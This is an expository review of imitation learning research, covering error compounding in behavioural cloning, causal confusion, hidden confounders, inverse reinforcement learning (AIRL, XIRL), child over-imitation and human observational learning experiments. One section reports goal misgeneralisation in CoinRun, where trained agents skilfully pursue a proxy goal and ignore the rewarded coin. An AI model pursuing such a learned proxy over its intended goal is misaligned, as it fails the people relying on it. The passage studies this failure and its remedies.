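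Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the guarantee that one of the learner's possible policies matches the expert. When none does, cloning can end up further from the expert than the best of those policies, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the run. The same holds for any method that adds up a penalty step by step, including methods that question the expert, and for programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. Another method avoids this growth in principle but is impractical to compute.

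Experts also make mistakes. Suppose the woman's hand slips on 5% of steps, and the robot is supposed to do as well as she would without slipping. In a 100-step job, only about one demonstration in 170 has no slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the number of recordings a learner needs can then grow exponentially with the length of the job. The number grows only polynomially if the learner can ask the same unreliable expert about situations it has reached itself. The researchers also trained models on sums and school mathematics problems with an unreliable teacher. Models that got feedback on their own attempts clearly outperformed models that copied recorded answers, though the two did about equally well when the teacher was reliable.

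Errors can be even worse for robots, because their actions are quantities such as forces, which a copy never gets exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Their argument uses two machines that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has an expert who keeps it steady, but whose corrections would destabilise the other machine. A learner that copies the demonstrations closely will therefore make one of the two unstable. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing produced larger errors at first but smaller errors in the end than every learned policy.

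That proof covers smooth policies that are learned only from the expert's records and choose one action at a time, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. One way to avoid the failure is to collect demonstrations varied enough to cover nearby situations. Another is action chunking, in which the robot chooses several actions at once and carries them out before choosing again. Almost all large robot systems now use action chunking.

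In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) traced part of the benefit of action chunking, where a policy predicts several actions at once, to delays in human behaviour. On 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, a policy that chose one action at a time, but from an image several steps old, did at least as well as chunking. People's actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, and a policy that reacts only to the latest image can't reproduce this delay well. This part of the problem does come from copying a person. Chunking had a further advantage on some other tasks, where it worked like a group of policies with different delays and using an old image was not enough.

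### The brake light

A learner can also predict the expert's actions almost perfectly for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of two networks trained to drive from the same recordings. The first is given images that show the road and the dashboard, and the second is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well.

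Suppose a network learns to copy a driver from camera pictures that show the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. If the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the rule "brake when the light is on" gives the right answer for all but the first of the 30 pictures, in which a pedestrian has stepped out and the light is still off. When a network that has learned this rule drives the car, it never starts braking, because the light stays off until it brakes.

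Giving a network more information can make it a worse copy. Suppose a network learns to drive by copying a person who brakes for pedestrians, and its input includes a dashboard light that comes on when the person brakes. The light predicts the braking as well as the pedestrian does, and nothing in the cloning formula favours the cause over the consequence. The network may therefore learn to brake only when the light is already on, and fail to stop for a pedestrian when it drives on its own. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to predict the braking from the pedestrian.

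De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they hadn't trained on. Yet those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions better, so testing the policies on more recordings would have favoured the wrong one.

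In an earlier experiment on driving in a realistic video game, a network given its car's past positions predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without them. But it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though these counts varied widely.

One remedy is to train a single network that can ignore any chosen set of inputs, and then find out which inputs it should use. The system can ask the expert about situations where versions of the policy that use different inputs disagree, or let those versions act and compare their rewards. Both methods need information that the recordings don't contain.

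Researchers disagree about why copied policies fail in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes several related failures, such as a driving policy that sees its own speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Some earlier work blames the change in situations once the learner takes over, and denies that confusion about causes is involved. So far each failure has needed its own fix, except that DAgger, a general but laborious method, queries the expert as the learner acts. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might, because DAgger supplies the missing feedback under either explanation.

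Watching contributes to the problem because a recording shows what the driver did, not why. But a network trained on recordings of its own driving could make the same mistake, since the light would coincide with braking in those recordings too.

### Copying someone who knew more

The learner could see the pedestrian, but sometimes the expert acts on something the learner can't see. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) relates the two problems through a hidden confounder, something unrecorded that affects both what the expert does and what the learner observes.

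In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use two boxes to explain the problem, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens the right box every time. The learner's records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The learner correctly concludes that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

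When the learner has to choose, it follows the records and picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because every opened box in the records held the prize. The correct probability is one half, but the learner has treated its own guess as if someone who knew the answer had made it.

To see where the mistake enters, let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. A learner that treats its own action as evidence calculates

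P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. It belongs in the formula when the expert chose the action, but must be left out when the learner chose it without knowing θ. Ortega and colleagues call this treating the action as an intervention. The learner may still learn from the action's consequences, but it can't infer anything about θ from the action itself.

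The error can even make a learner more confident in an option after it fails. In one of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the learner tries machine 3, the extra factor multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by six. If the machine then pays nothing, those odds fall to a third of that, which is still twice their starting value. Without the extra factor, the loss would correctly have cut the odds to a third of their starting value.

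Ortega and colleagues ran each version of the learner three times, for 20 rounds each time. The learner that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs. The corrected learner ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three. These six runs only illustrate the arithmetic, which doesn't depend on them.

More data or a larger network won't remove this error, because the learner already predicts the expert correctly. DAgger was meant to solve a different problem, in which questioning the expert matters less as the learner's predictions improve, but the remedy here is similar. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, says what they would have done at each point of the learner's run, and the learner trains on those answers. Ortega and colleagues saw no general solution from recordings alone without assumptions about what is hidden. *Imitation Learning for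 Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) fits this account, since repeated questioning in its experiments helped most when the expert had full information.

This failure does come from watching someone else. If the learner had made the recorded choices itself, seeing only what it sees now, those choices couldn't have depended on information it lacked. The failure also disappears when the learner can see the hidden fact or infer it from what it sees. If the woman leaves one corner of the table dry because she knows the varnish is fresh, a robot that can't tell fresh varnish from old might leave a corner dry at random and then treat that corner as freshly varnished. A visible "wet paint" sign in every recording would solve the problem.

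### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent can learn from recordings how to find out what causes what. If the recordings show an expert experimenting and then using the results, the agent might copy that procedure in a new case and get new results.

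The simplest task has five variables, A to E, which influence one another in a pattern that changes with every episode. The agent first has five steps in which it can set variables and see how the others change. It is then told which variable to make as large as possible. The expert sets each variable in turn, works out the pattern of influences, and chooses the best action for the goal. The agent was trained only by behavioural cloning on records of the expert doing this.

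In all the training records, D had no influence on E, either directly or through other variables, though the two could still rise and fall together if something else influenced both. In the tests, D was the strongest influence on E. In the harder version, setting D was also the best way to raise E. The agent could not simply treat D and E as other variables under new names, because each variable had its own place in the agent's input and its own action, and the network was not built to treat variables as interchangeable.

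The agent still came close to the best possible reward in the tests. A simpler rule might have achieved some of this, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of four heuristics:

| Heuristic | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Value | Repeats the experiment that gave the target variable its highest value |
| Change | Repeats the experiment that changed the target most, reversing it if the change was downwards |
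| Total correlation | Uses the variable that goes most closely with the target |
| Partial correlation | Does the same after allowing for the other variables |

The heuristics often pick the same action as the expert, so an occasional match with one of them is weak evidence that the agent was using it. The agent's choices agreed with the best strategy significantly more often than with any of the four heuristics, both in training and in the tests. The two correlation rules are the most important comparison because they represent what a learner could do by noticing which variables are correlated. Further tests confirmed that the agent had to run its own experiments rather than just observe the variables.

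The agent could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. When the cue marked a new combination, the agent soon learned to test only those five, once each.

A harder task used images. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these counted in each episode, and the agent got a reward for picking up the object that was unique in that respect. It could experiment by using a magic wand to make an object unique in one respect, then picking it up to see whether a reward followed. After three such experiments, it had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different way. The agent coped with new combinations of features, and with a set-up that made all three kinds of experiment harder than in any training episode.

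In this task, the agent learned and generalised better when it also had to predict short explanations during training, for instance that shape was what counted and that this object had a unique shape. In another version, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so it was impossible to tell from the records which of the three counted. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

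Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Four worked examples used two of the three features, and the test required the remaining one. The model succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

These results don't contradict Ortega and colleagues. In the task with five variables, the record included the experiments the expert used to find out what it needed, so the learner could work out everything the expert knew when it chose. The learner also had an effectively unlimited supply of first-person records. The patterns of influence were small and contained no loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also learn by acting to be more robust.

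As for the three checks, the tests put the agent in new and demanding situations without the expert. But the task specified which variable to increase, and no other reward competed with that goal. So the experiment is good evidence that an agent can keep using a learned method without the demonstrator, but little evidence about whether it cares about the result.

### Failing with rewards of one's own

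Agents that learn from their own rewards can fail in the same way, which suggests that watching others is not the main source of these failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

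This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the goal it had in training. The agents had plenty of feedback on their own actions, and the reward was for getting the coin. But getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, so the feedback could not distinguish the two goals. The failure became rarer when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

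For both the CoinRun agents and the network that braked for the light, two rules fitted the training data equally well, or nearly so, and the agent learned the one that later failed. Letting an agent act for itself helps only if its actions lead to situations where the rules give different results. DAgger produces such situations by letting the learner make mistakes. The records in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments also contained them, because the expert was experimenting, and where the records were ambiguous, the explanations resolved the ambiguity.

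Learning from records has some advantages. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, notes that methods using recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. An agent can learn a usable method of investigation from someone else's records, and it can learn the wrong goal from its own rewards, so we should not equate watching with mimicry and acting with understanding. To predict what a copied policy will do in the neighbour's kitchen, it is more useful to know what else would have fitted the training data and whether the robot can test its guesses there.

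## Copying the action or inferring the goal

A robot that has only copied the woman's movements will struggle when the next table is higher or stands against a wall. If it had inferred that she wanted a clean table, it could look for other ways to clean it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal by looking for a reward under which the recorded behaviour would have been sensible.

People don't always do the best thing, so the usual method, called maximum entropy, doesn't assume that they do. It treats runs with more reward as more likely. Where each action has one definite result, the probability of a run τ is

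P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) )

and the method looks for the reward r that makes the recorded runs most probable. A run that collects one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

### Many rewards fit

Unfortunately, many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Take any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and add this to the reward for every step:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

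Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same. When the agent leaves a situation, it loses whatever it gained by entering. Over a long run, only the term for the starting point remains, and no policy can change where the agent started.

Suppose the woman takes a lift from the kitchen to fetch a clean cloth. The top button takes her to the upstairs landing, from which she can walk to the cloths, and the bottom button takes her to the cellar. She always presses the top one. A reward of 1 point for getting a cloth explains this. So does a reward that also gives her 5 points for pressing the top button and deducts 5 when she walks from the landing to the cloths. (Here Φ is 5 for the landing and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 1.) Under both rewards, going up for a cloth earns 1 point in total and going to the cellar earns nothing.

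Then an electrician swaps the wires. A robot with the plain reward learns to press the bottom button and gets its cloth. A robot with the padded reward still earns 5 points for pressing the top button, but that button now leads to the cellar, where the robot never has to give the points back. It loses 4 points overall if it fetches a cloth using the bottom button. So it goes to the cellar, and more practice won't help, because the cellar is the best choice under its reward.

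A system can infer a reward and still have learned only to copy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is likely when nothing restricts the reward. In the simplest version of their method, the learned reward for an action ends up as the logarithm of the probability that the expert would choose it, so an agent that maximises this reward is imitating the expert's choices.

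### A reward for situations only

Their remedy, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, trains a classifier against a learner, much as *Third-Person Imitation Learning* did. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner would take the action, and f has two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

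The function g is the reward. In the version meant for transfer, it depends only on the situation s, so in the lift example it cannot reward the act of pressing a button. The h terms have the same form as the Φ terms above, so they can absorb the padding. The learner practises with a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which is high when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. Afterwards the researchers keep g, discard h, and train a new policy on g in the changed environment.

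Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward, apart from a constant, if each action has a definite result, the situations are linked closely enough, and the true reward depends only on the situation. The last condition excludes some of what people do, such as bowing for its own sake.

In one test, a wall in a small maze forced the agent to go round to the left during training and to the right afterwards. Only AIRL with the restricted reward consistently got the agent to the goal. Without the restriction, the learned reward favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked. In another test, the researchers inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A disabled ant that trained on the inferred reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. It scored 130.3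 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 for one that trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 and didn't move the disabled ant forwards at all.

The comparison with the copied policy is a little unfair because that policy got no practice with the damaged body. The maze is better evidence because both versions of the method had practice there, and only the one with the restriction succeeded. But on a running task where the environment did not change, the restriction roughly halved AIRL's score, from 1,839.8 to 891.9.

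Restricting the reward means guessing what sort of thing the demonstrator wants, whereas watching the demonstrator in another environment provides evidence. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that demonstrations in as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity, if the environments work differently enough, and offers algorithms for choosing which environments to ask the expert about. One trip in the rewired lift would show whether the woman cared about the top button itself, since she would now press the bottom one if she didn't.

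### Goals from videos of other bodies

AIRL needs records of the demonstrator's states and actions. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) inferred a reward from video alone, using demonstrators with different bodies. In the paper's example, a person putting five pens in a cup will probably scoop up all five, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one by one. Their movements have little in common, but both start with no pens in the cup and end with five.

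XIRL learns to recognise that progress by matching videos. A network φ turns each frame into a list of numbers. The method takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar point in another, and then looks for the most similar point back in the first. Training penalises the squared distance between the frame where it started and the one where it came back. A frame with three pens in the cup should lead to a frame with three pens in the other video, and from there back to itself, whoever is moving the pens and however fast. The reward is then

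r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where g is the average of φ over the last frames of all the videos and κ sets the scale. Unlike the pouring robot of Sermanet and colleagues, a learner loses nothing by working faster than the demonstrator.

Zakka and colleagues ran their main test in a flat simulated world where an agent swept three pieces of debris into a zone. Three agents were sticks of different lengths, and the fourth was a gripper that needed more than twice as much time as the longest stick. The researchers learned a reward from 1,000 videos of each of three agents and used it to train the remaining one. Agents trained with this reward learned faster than those trained with the other learned rewards in the comparison. Real videos of people also helped a simulated robot arm learn to push an object, though the researchers did not try a physical robot.

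By 2026, much of this work was done with vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Given images of a robot and a written description of its task, they score how well the robot is doing. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys models that score progress, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses vision-language models to produce rewards while a robot practises. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings of real robots, with scores that people had checked. A fairly small model trained for the job did best overall, and more accurate scores led to better robot performance, but accuracy varied a great deal between robot bodies and scenes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the task description can produce contradictory rewards for the same robot movement.

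These newer systems avoid most of the inference because a person tells them the goal. XIRL had to infer it from the videos. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) points out that XIRL assumes every demonstration succeeds. This made the goal easy to find, because XIRL could treat the way the videos ended as the goal, but it would do the same if every video ended with the pens on the floor.

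### Acts that children never saw completed

Toddlers can do better than that. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months with five objects made for the study, so that none of the children could have seen them before. One was a small dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart. Another ten watched the adult try and fail three times, one hand slipping off an end each time. The adult said nothing about the task and didn't look disappointed. Two other groups saw neither the act nor the attempt, though in one the adult handled the objects in other ways.

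Children who had seen only the failures pulled the dumbbell apart, hung the loop on its prong and so on. The slipping hands might merely have drawn attention to the ends of the dumbbell, or the movement itself might have suggested pulling, so Meltzoff built a mechanical device that traced the same path as the adult's hands. Children who watched the device did not produce the acts. The groups were small, but this is strong evidence that children of this age infer what a person is trying to do.

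A child who learns from an adult that a toy can be pulled apart might then do it because it is fun. The child's action is therefore weaker evidence about what the child wants.

What children copy also depends on what they think the goal is. *Imitation* (Meltzoff and Williamson, 2013) describes experiments in which an adult reached across the body to touch an ear. Children often touched the correct ear but used the nearer hand. When the adult made the same reach to an empty spot beside the ear, children were more likely to copy the reach itself. With nothing there to touch, the movement was the most likely goal. In another experiment, three-year-olds watched an adult alternate between steps for feeding a doll and steps for putting it to bed. When the children later acted out the steps, they tended to group them by goal, though they had never seen them in that order.

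The evidence that infants reason about why someone chose an action is more disputed. In the forehead experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, infants copied the woman's head movement less when a blanket covered her hands. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* proposes that the blanket may simply have distracted them. In that paper's experiments, infants who had first got used to the blanket copied the head movement about as often as when her hands were free. A new distraction reduced copying even when her hands were free, though that result was less clear-cut.

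Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed instead that infants copy what their own bodies can do. A baby who leans forward to touch a lamp with its forehead needs its hands on the table. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes their test, in which one woman rested her hands on two balls on the table and another held her hands in the air. Infants copied most when the woman's hands were down on the table, with or without the balls. If they had been reasoning about her choices, they should have copied her less when the balls kept her hands occupied. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that these results have other explanations. An experiment with 12-month-olds, in which a barrier sometimes forced the adult's choice, also matched the original pattern. But the study of 13-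 to 16-month-olds found no sign of rational inference, although the infants could repeat the head movement from memory. Meltzoff's experiments, in which adults tried and failed to complete an action, are safer evidence that very young children infer goals.

### Useless steps

Children seem to get worse at this as they get a few years older. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a tool. Some of the demonstrated actions were useless. When the box was opaque, neither species could see which ones, and both often copied everything. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees skipped the useless actions, but the children kept copying them.

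Psychologists call this over-imitation, and they disagree about why children do it. *The hidden structure of overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) attributes it to a mistaken belief about causes. The researchers first trained children aged three to five to spot pointless steps, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children then watched an adult use new objects whose workings were visible. The children still copied the pointless steps, even under time pressure and after the adult had told them to do only what was necessary. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how the object works. In Rigoli's terms, the mistake would lie in the transition function, and the child's goal would still be the toy. On a milder version of the idea, children copy everything at first and drop steps as they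 gain experience.

Other researchers think that children take the useless step for a social rule, like bowing, rather than a movement needed to open the box. On this view, the child believes that everybody ought to open such a box this way and that leaving out a step is a mistake.

According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, supporters of an affiliative account hold that children copy because they want to belong and to be like the person they watched. Meltzoff and Williamson describe a supporting experiment. Five-year-olds watched either a neutral film or a short film in which moving shapes left another shape out of their ball game. Those who had seen the exclusion copied more exactly how an adult turned on a light.

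Each account is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found over-imitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social contact with the demonstrator, so it is hard to attribute to a wish to please. Adults also copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to research cited in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. If children copied these steps because they don't understand causes, adults should copy them less.

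The accounts may well apply at different moments. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally often at first. Once they knew that the task had more than one solution, they preferred to copy the kind one. Perhaps children copy for information when they have no other information, and for social reasons when they have a choice.

A psychologist watching a child tap a box is in much the same position as the algorithm observing the woman in the lift. The child might want the toy and think tapping is necessary, want to do things properly, or want the adult's company. Finding out that the box opens without the tap gives the child a clear reason to stop only if they were tapping to get the toy.

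### When adults switch

Adults also use both strategies, and an experiment by Charpentier and colleagues shows when they rely on each. In a slot-machine task, participants could repeat the demonstrator's recent choices or work out which colour of token was valuable. To make copying harder, the researchers changed the valuable colour five times in volatile blocks, compared with once in stable blocks of 30 trials, so that the demonstrator's past choices became a poor guide. To make the second strategy harder, they made some machines less predictable. A clear machine gave its three colours with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, and an unclear one with 50%, 30% and 20%, so the best choice for a given goal was harder to work out.

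The table shows the average probability that a goal-inference model gave to people's actual choices, minus the average probability that a copying model gave to them. A positive number means the goal-inference model predicted the choices better.

| Condition | First group of 30 | Second group of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear machines, stable colour | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Clear machines, volatile colour | 0.059 | 0.061 |
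| Unclear machines, volatile colour | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Unclear machines, stable colour | −0.053 | −0.045 |

People inferred the demonstrator's goal when the machines made that easy, and copied the demonstrator's actions when inference was hard and the demonstrator was consistent. When both strategies were difficult, neither predicted people's choices better than the other. Charpentier and colleagues explain this with a model that gives more weight to inference when inference has made reliable predictions. The model predicted 76.5% of choices in the first group and 74.9% in the second, compared with about 68% for inference alone and 71% to 72% for copying alone. The researchers registered the analysis before testing the second group, which makes the agreement between the two groups stronger evidence.

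The shift was a matter of degree. By the model's estimate, people relied on inference 47% of the time in the conditions that most favoured copying and 60% in those that most favoured inference. In the second group, the figures were 43% and 55%. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, found that many participants weighed learning from others against learning from their own results in a similar way, but others did not. Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, wonder whether the model will hold outside this one task. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman found no evidence in their fishing game that people choose between copying and inference by weighing costs against benefits, though this is not quite the same as choosing by reliability.

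### Knowing a goal without wanting it

Gonzalez and Chang compare the two strategies to ordering lunch abroad from a menu you can't read. You can order what the person in front of you ordered, which will get you fed, though you may not like it. Or you can try to work out what each person in the queue wants and follow someone who wants what you want, which only helps if you already have tastes of your own.

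*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* tested whether people copy an agent's actions or infer its goals, using slot machines and hidden foods. Each participant watched one agent with similar tastes and one with opposite tastes. Copying the second agent would have given participants the food they liked least. They chose their own best machine about as often after watching either agent, though they made more bad choices after watching the one with opposite tastes. While they watched, activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked the choice's value to the agent, even when its value to the participant was the opposite. Participants had a good idea of what the agent wanted but kept their own preferences.

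In machines, too, inferring a goal is separate from adopting it. The damaged ant pursued the reward that AIRL had inferred because Fu and colleagues trained it on that reward. They could have used the same reward to train a second ant to obstruct the first. Inferring and adopting may be less separate in people. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* argues that seeing someone choose an option can itself make that option more valuable to the watcher. But people can infer a goal without adopting it, and sometimes they have good reason not to adopt it. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, people steered a robot through a landscape of trees and red ground, with a monster that would eat the robot if they met. They worked out which kinds of ground the monster preferred and used that to keep the robot away from the monster.

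## Whether watching changes what the watcher values

Suppose the person ahead of you in the lunch queue orders the fish, and so do you. You might have chosen it because it was the last thing you heard, or because you gave her taste some weight. Watching her has changed what you value only if the fish starts to seem better to you, so that you keep ordering it after she has moved to another office.

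In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Anis Najar and colleagues turned these three possibilities into formulas and tested which best predicted people's choices.

### Three formulas

All three start from an ordinary account of trial and error. A person keeps a value Q for each option, starting at 0, and usually picks the option with the higher value. After choosing option c and getting a result r, which is 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, the person updates the value:

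Q(c) ← Q(c) + α_p [r − Q(c)]

The learning rate α_p, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the value. The hypotheses differ in what happens when the person sees a demonstrator choose option d.

Under decision biasing, the watcher's values stay as they were. Only the probability π of choosing d next time goes up:

π(d) ← π(d) + α_i [1 − π(d)]

where α_i is the strength of imitation. Under model-based imitation, the watcher builds a separate set of values for the demonstrator, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and lets them influence the choice without mixing them into their own. Under value shaping, the demonstration changes the watcher's own value for the option:

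Q(d) ← Q(d) + α_i [1 − Q(d)]

This is the trial-and-error formula with r set to 1, so seeing someone choose an option has the same kind of effect as choosing it oneself and winning a point, even though the watcher never sees whether the demonstrator won.

### What people did

Participants came in pairs and chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols. In the first experiment, with 24 people, one symbol won a point 70% of the time and lost one 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. On some trials they saw which symbol the other person had picked, with a question mark in place of the result. They thought they were watching each other, but a computer generated the choices. A skilled demonstrator picked the better symbol 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20% of the time. (A demonstrator who was right half the time would have kept switching, and so would have differed from the skilled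 one in consistency as well as skill.)

Everyone in the first experiment watched both kinds of demonstrator. In the second, 44 people each watched only one kind, and the symbols were harder to tell apart, with odds of 60% and 40%. Compared with learning alone, watching a skilled demonstrator raised the share of correct choices by 5 percentage points, and watching an unskilled one lowered it by 4. The third experiment used data that other researchers had collected from 302 people, with odds that drifted over time. The demonstrations were recordings of two earlier participants, one who had picked the better symbol about 84% of the time and one who had picked it about 60% of the time.

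The researchers calculated how well each model predicted each person's choices, penalising models for extra adjustable settings. They then estimated the share of people each model described best. The baseline was a fourth model that ignored the demonstrator.

| Experiment | Demonstrator | Best model | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Skilled | Value shaping | 90% |
| First | Unskilled | Ignoring the demonstrator | 100% |
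| Second | Skilled | Value shaping | 100% |
| Second | Unskilled | Ignoring the demonstrator | 63% |
| Third | Both | Value shaping | 53% |

The order of the trials helped to rule out the possibility that demonstrations only briefly biased people's choices. People could see up to seven demonstrations in a row, and could also make several private choices in a row. If a demonstration only biases the next choice, people should match it less often on their second private choice than on their first. Simulated learners with this bias did so, even when the model was improved to let the effects of several demonstrations add up. But in real people, the influence of a skilled demonstrator carried over to the second choice.

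Model-based imitation could also explain the lasting influence. A watcher who remembers what the demonstrator likes can act on it two choices later, and the influence also lasted in simulations of this model. The case for value shaping over model-based imitation therefore depends on overall fit. Value shaping fitted the choices better, and both models had the same number of adjustable settings. Najar and colleagues also generated artificial choices from each model and confirmed that their method could identify which model had produced them.

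People never saw the demonstrator's results, so the researchers suggest that they decided whom to copy by judging the demonstrator against their own current values. In their model, the strength of imitation moves towards 1 each time the demonstrator picks the option the watcher already thinks is better, and towards 0 each time they disagree. This model fitted better than one with a fixed strength in each of the first two experiments.

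If that is right, watching will mostly strengthen values people already have. But early demonstrators have an advantage. When both options are still at 0, the formula counts any choice as agreement, so the first demonstrations can create the opinion the watcher uses to judge later ones.

### Two demonstrations and a loss

Say both learning rates are 0.3. One demonstration raises the value of a symbol from 0 to 0.3. A second raises it to

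0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.51

The watcher then chooses the symbol and loses a point:

0.51 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.06

Two demonstrations gave the watcher a clear preference for something they had never tried, and one bad result of their own nearly removed it. In the version that fitted best, the symbol the demonstrator passes over also loses value, but the result is similar. The gap between the symbols grows to 1.02, and one loss cuts it to 0.11.

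Values learned by watching are not especially fragile. Two wins of the watcher's own would also have raised the symbol's value to 0.51, and a loss would then have lowered it by the same amount, because the model does not record where a value in Q came from. The source matters when the value is being learned. In all three experiments, people gave less weight to a demonstration than to a result of their own. If the rate for one's own results is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the single loss lowers the value from 0.51 to about −0.09.

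Someone who wants points also has good reason to give up a losing symbol. Doing so counts against commitment only if the symbol was supposed to matter for its own sake, and people in the experiment had no reason to think it did.

There are other reasons for caution. Participants had to copy the demonstrator's choice before the task would continue, so making the choice, not just watching it, may have strengthened their preference. The measure of lasting influence covered only two private choices. The odds drifted in the third experiment, but nobody reversed them after a run of demonstrations to see how long the copied preference would last.

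The word "value" is also a little too strong. In a single-step task, a person behaves the same way whether watching adds a bonus to an option's reward, raises its value or makes them more inclined to choose it, and Najar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these. A lasting habit of picking one symbol would fit their data too. Moving the token from one lever to the other, as in the earlier example, would distinguish such a habit from a change in value. The researchers nevertheless suggest that people take on others' preferences as their own.

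### Other people's rewards in the brain

Decision biasing came out of a brain-imaging study. In *Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010) scanned 21 people who chose between two patterns, one of which gave a good result 80% of the time and the other 20%. Participants chose once after each choice by another player, so the researchers could not tell a brief bias from a lasting change. The researchers varied what participants saw. When participants saw only the other player's choices, they picked the same pattern on 66.4% of trials. When they also saw the results, they copied less, picking the same pattern on 41.1% of trials, and chose the better pattern more often.

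Learning from someone else's results works through what researchers call an observational prediction error. *Developmental Changes in Learning* writes it as

δ_obs = r_obs − Q

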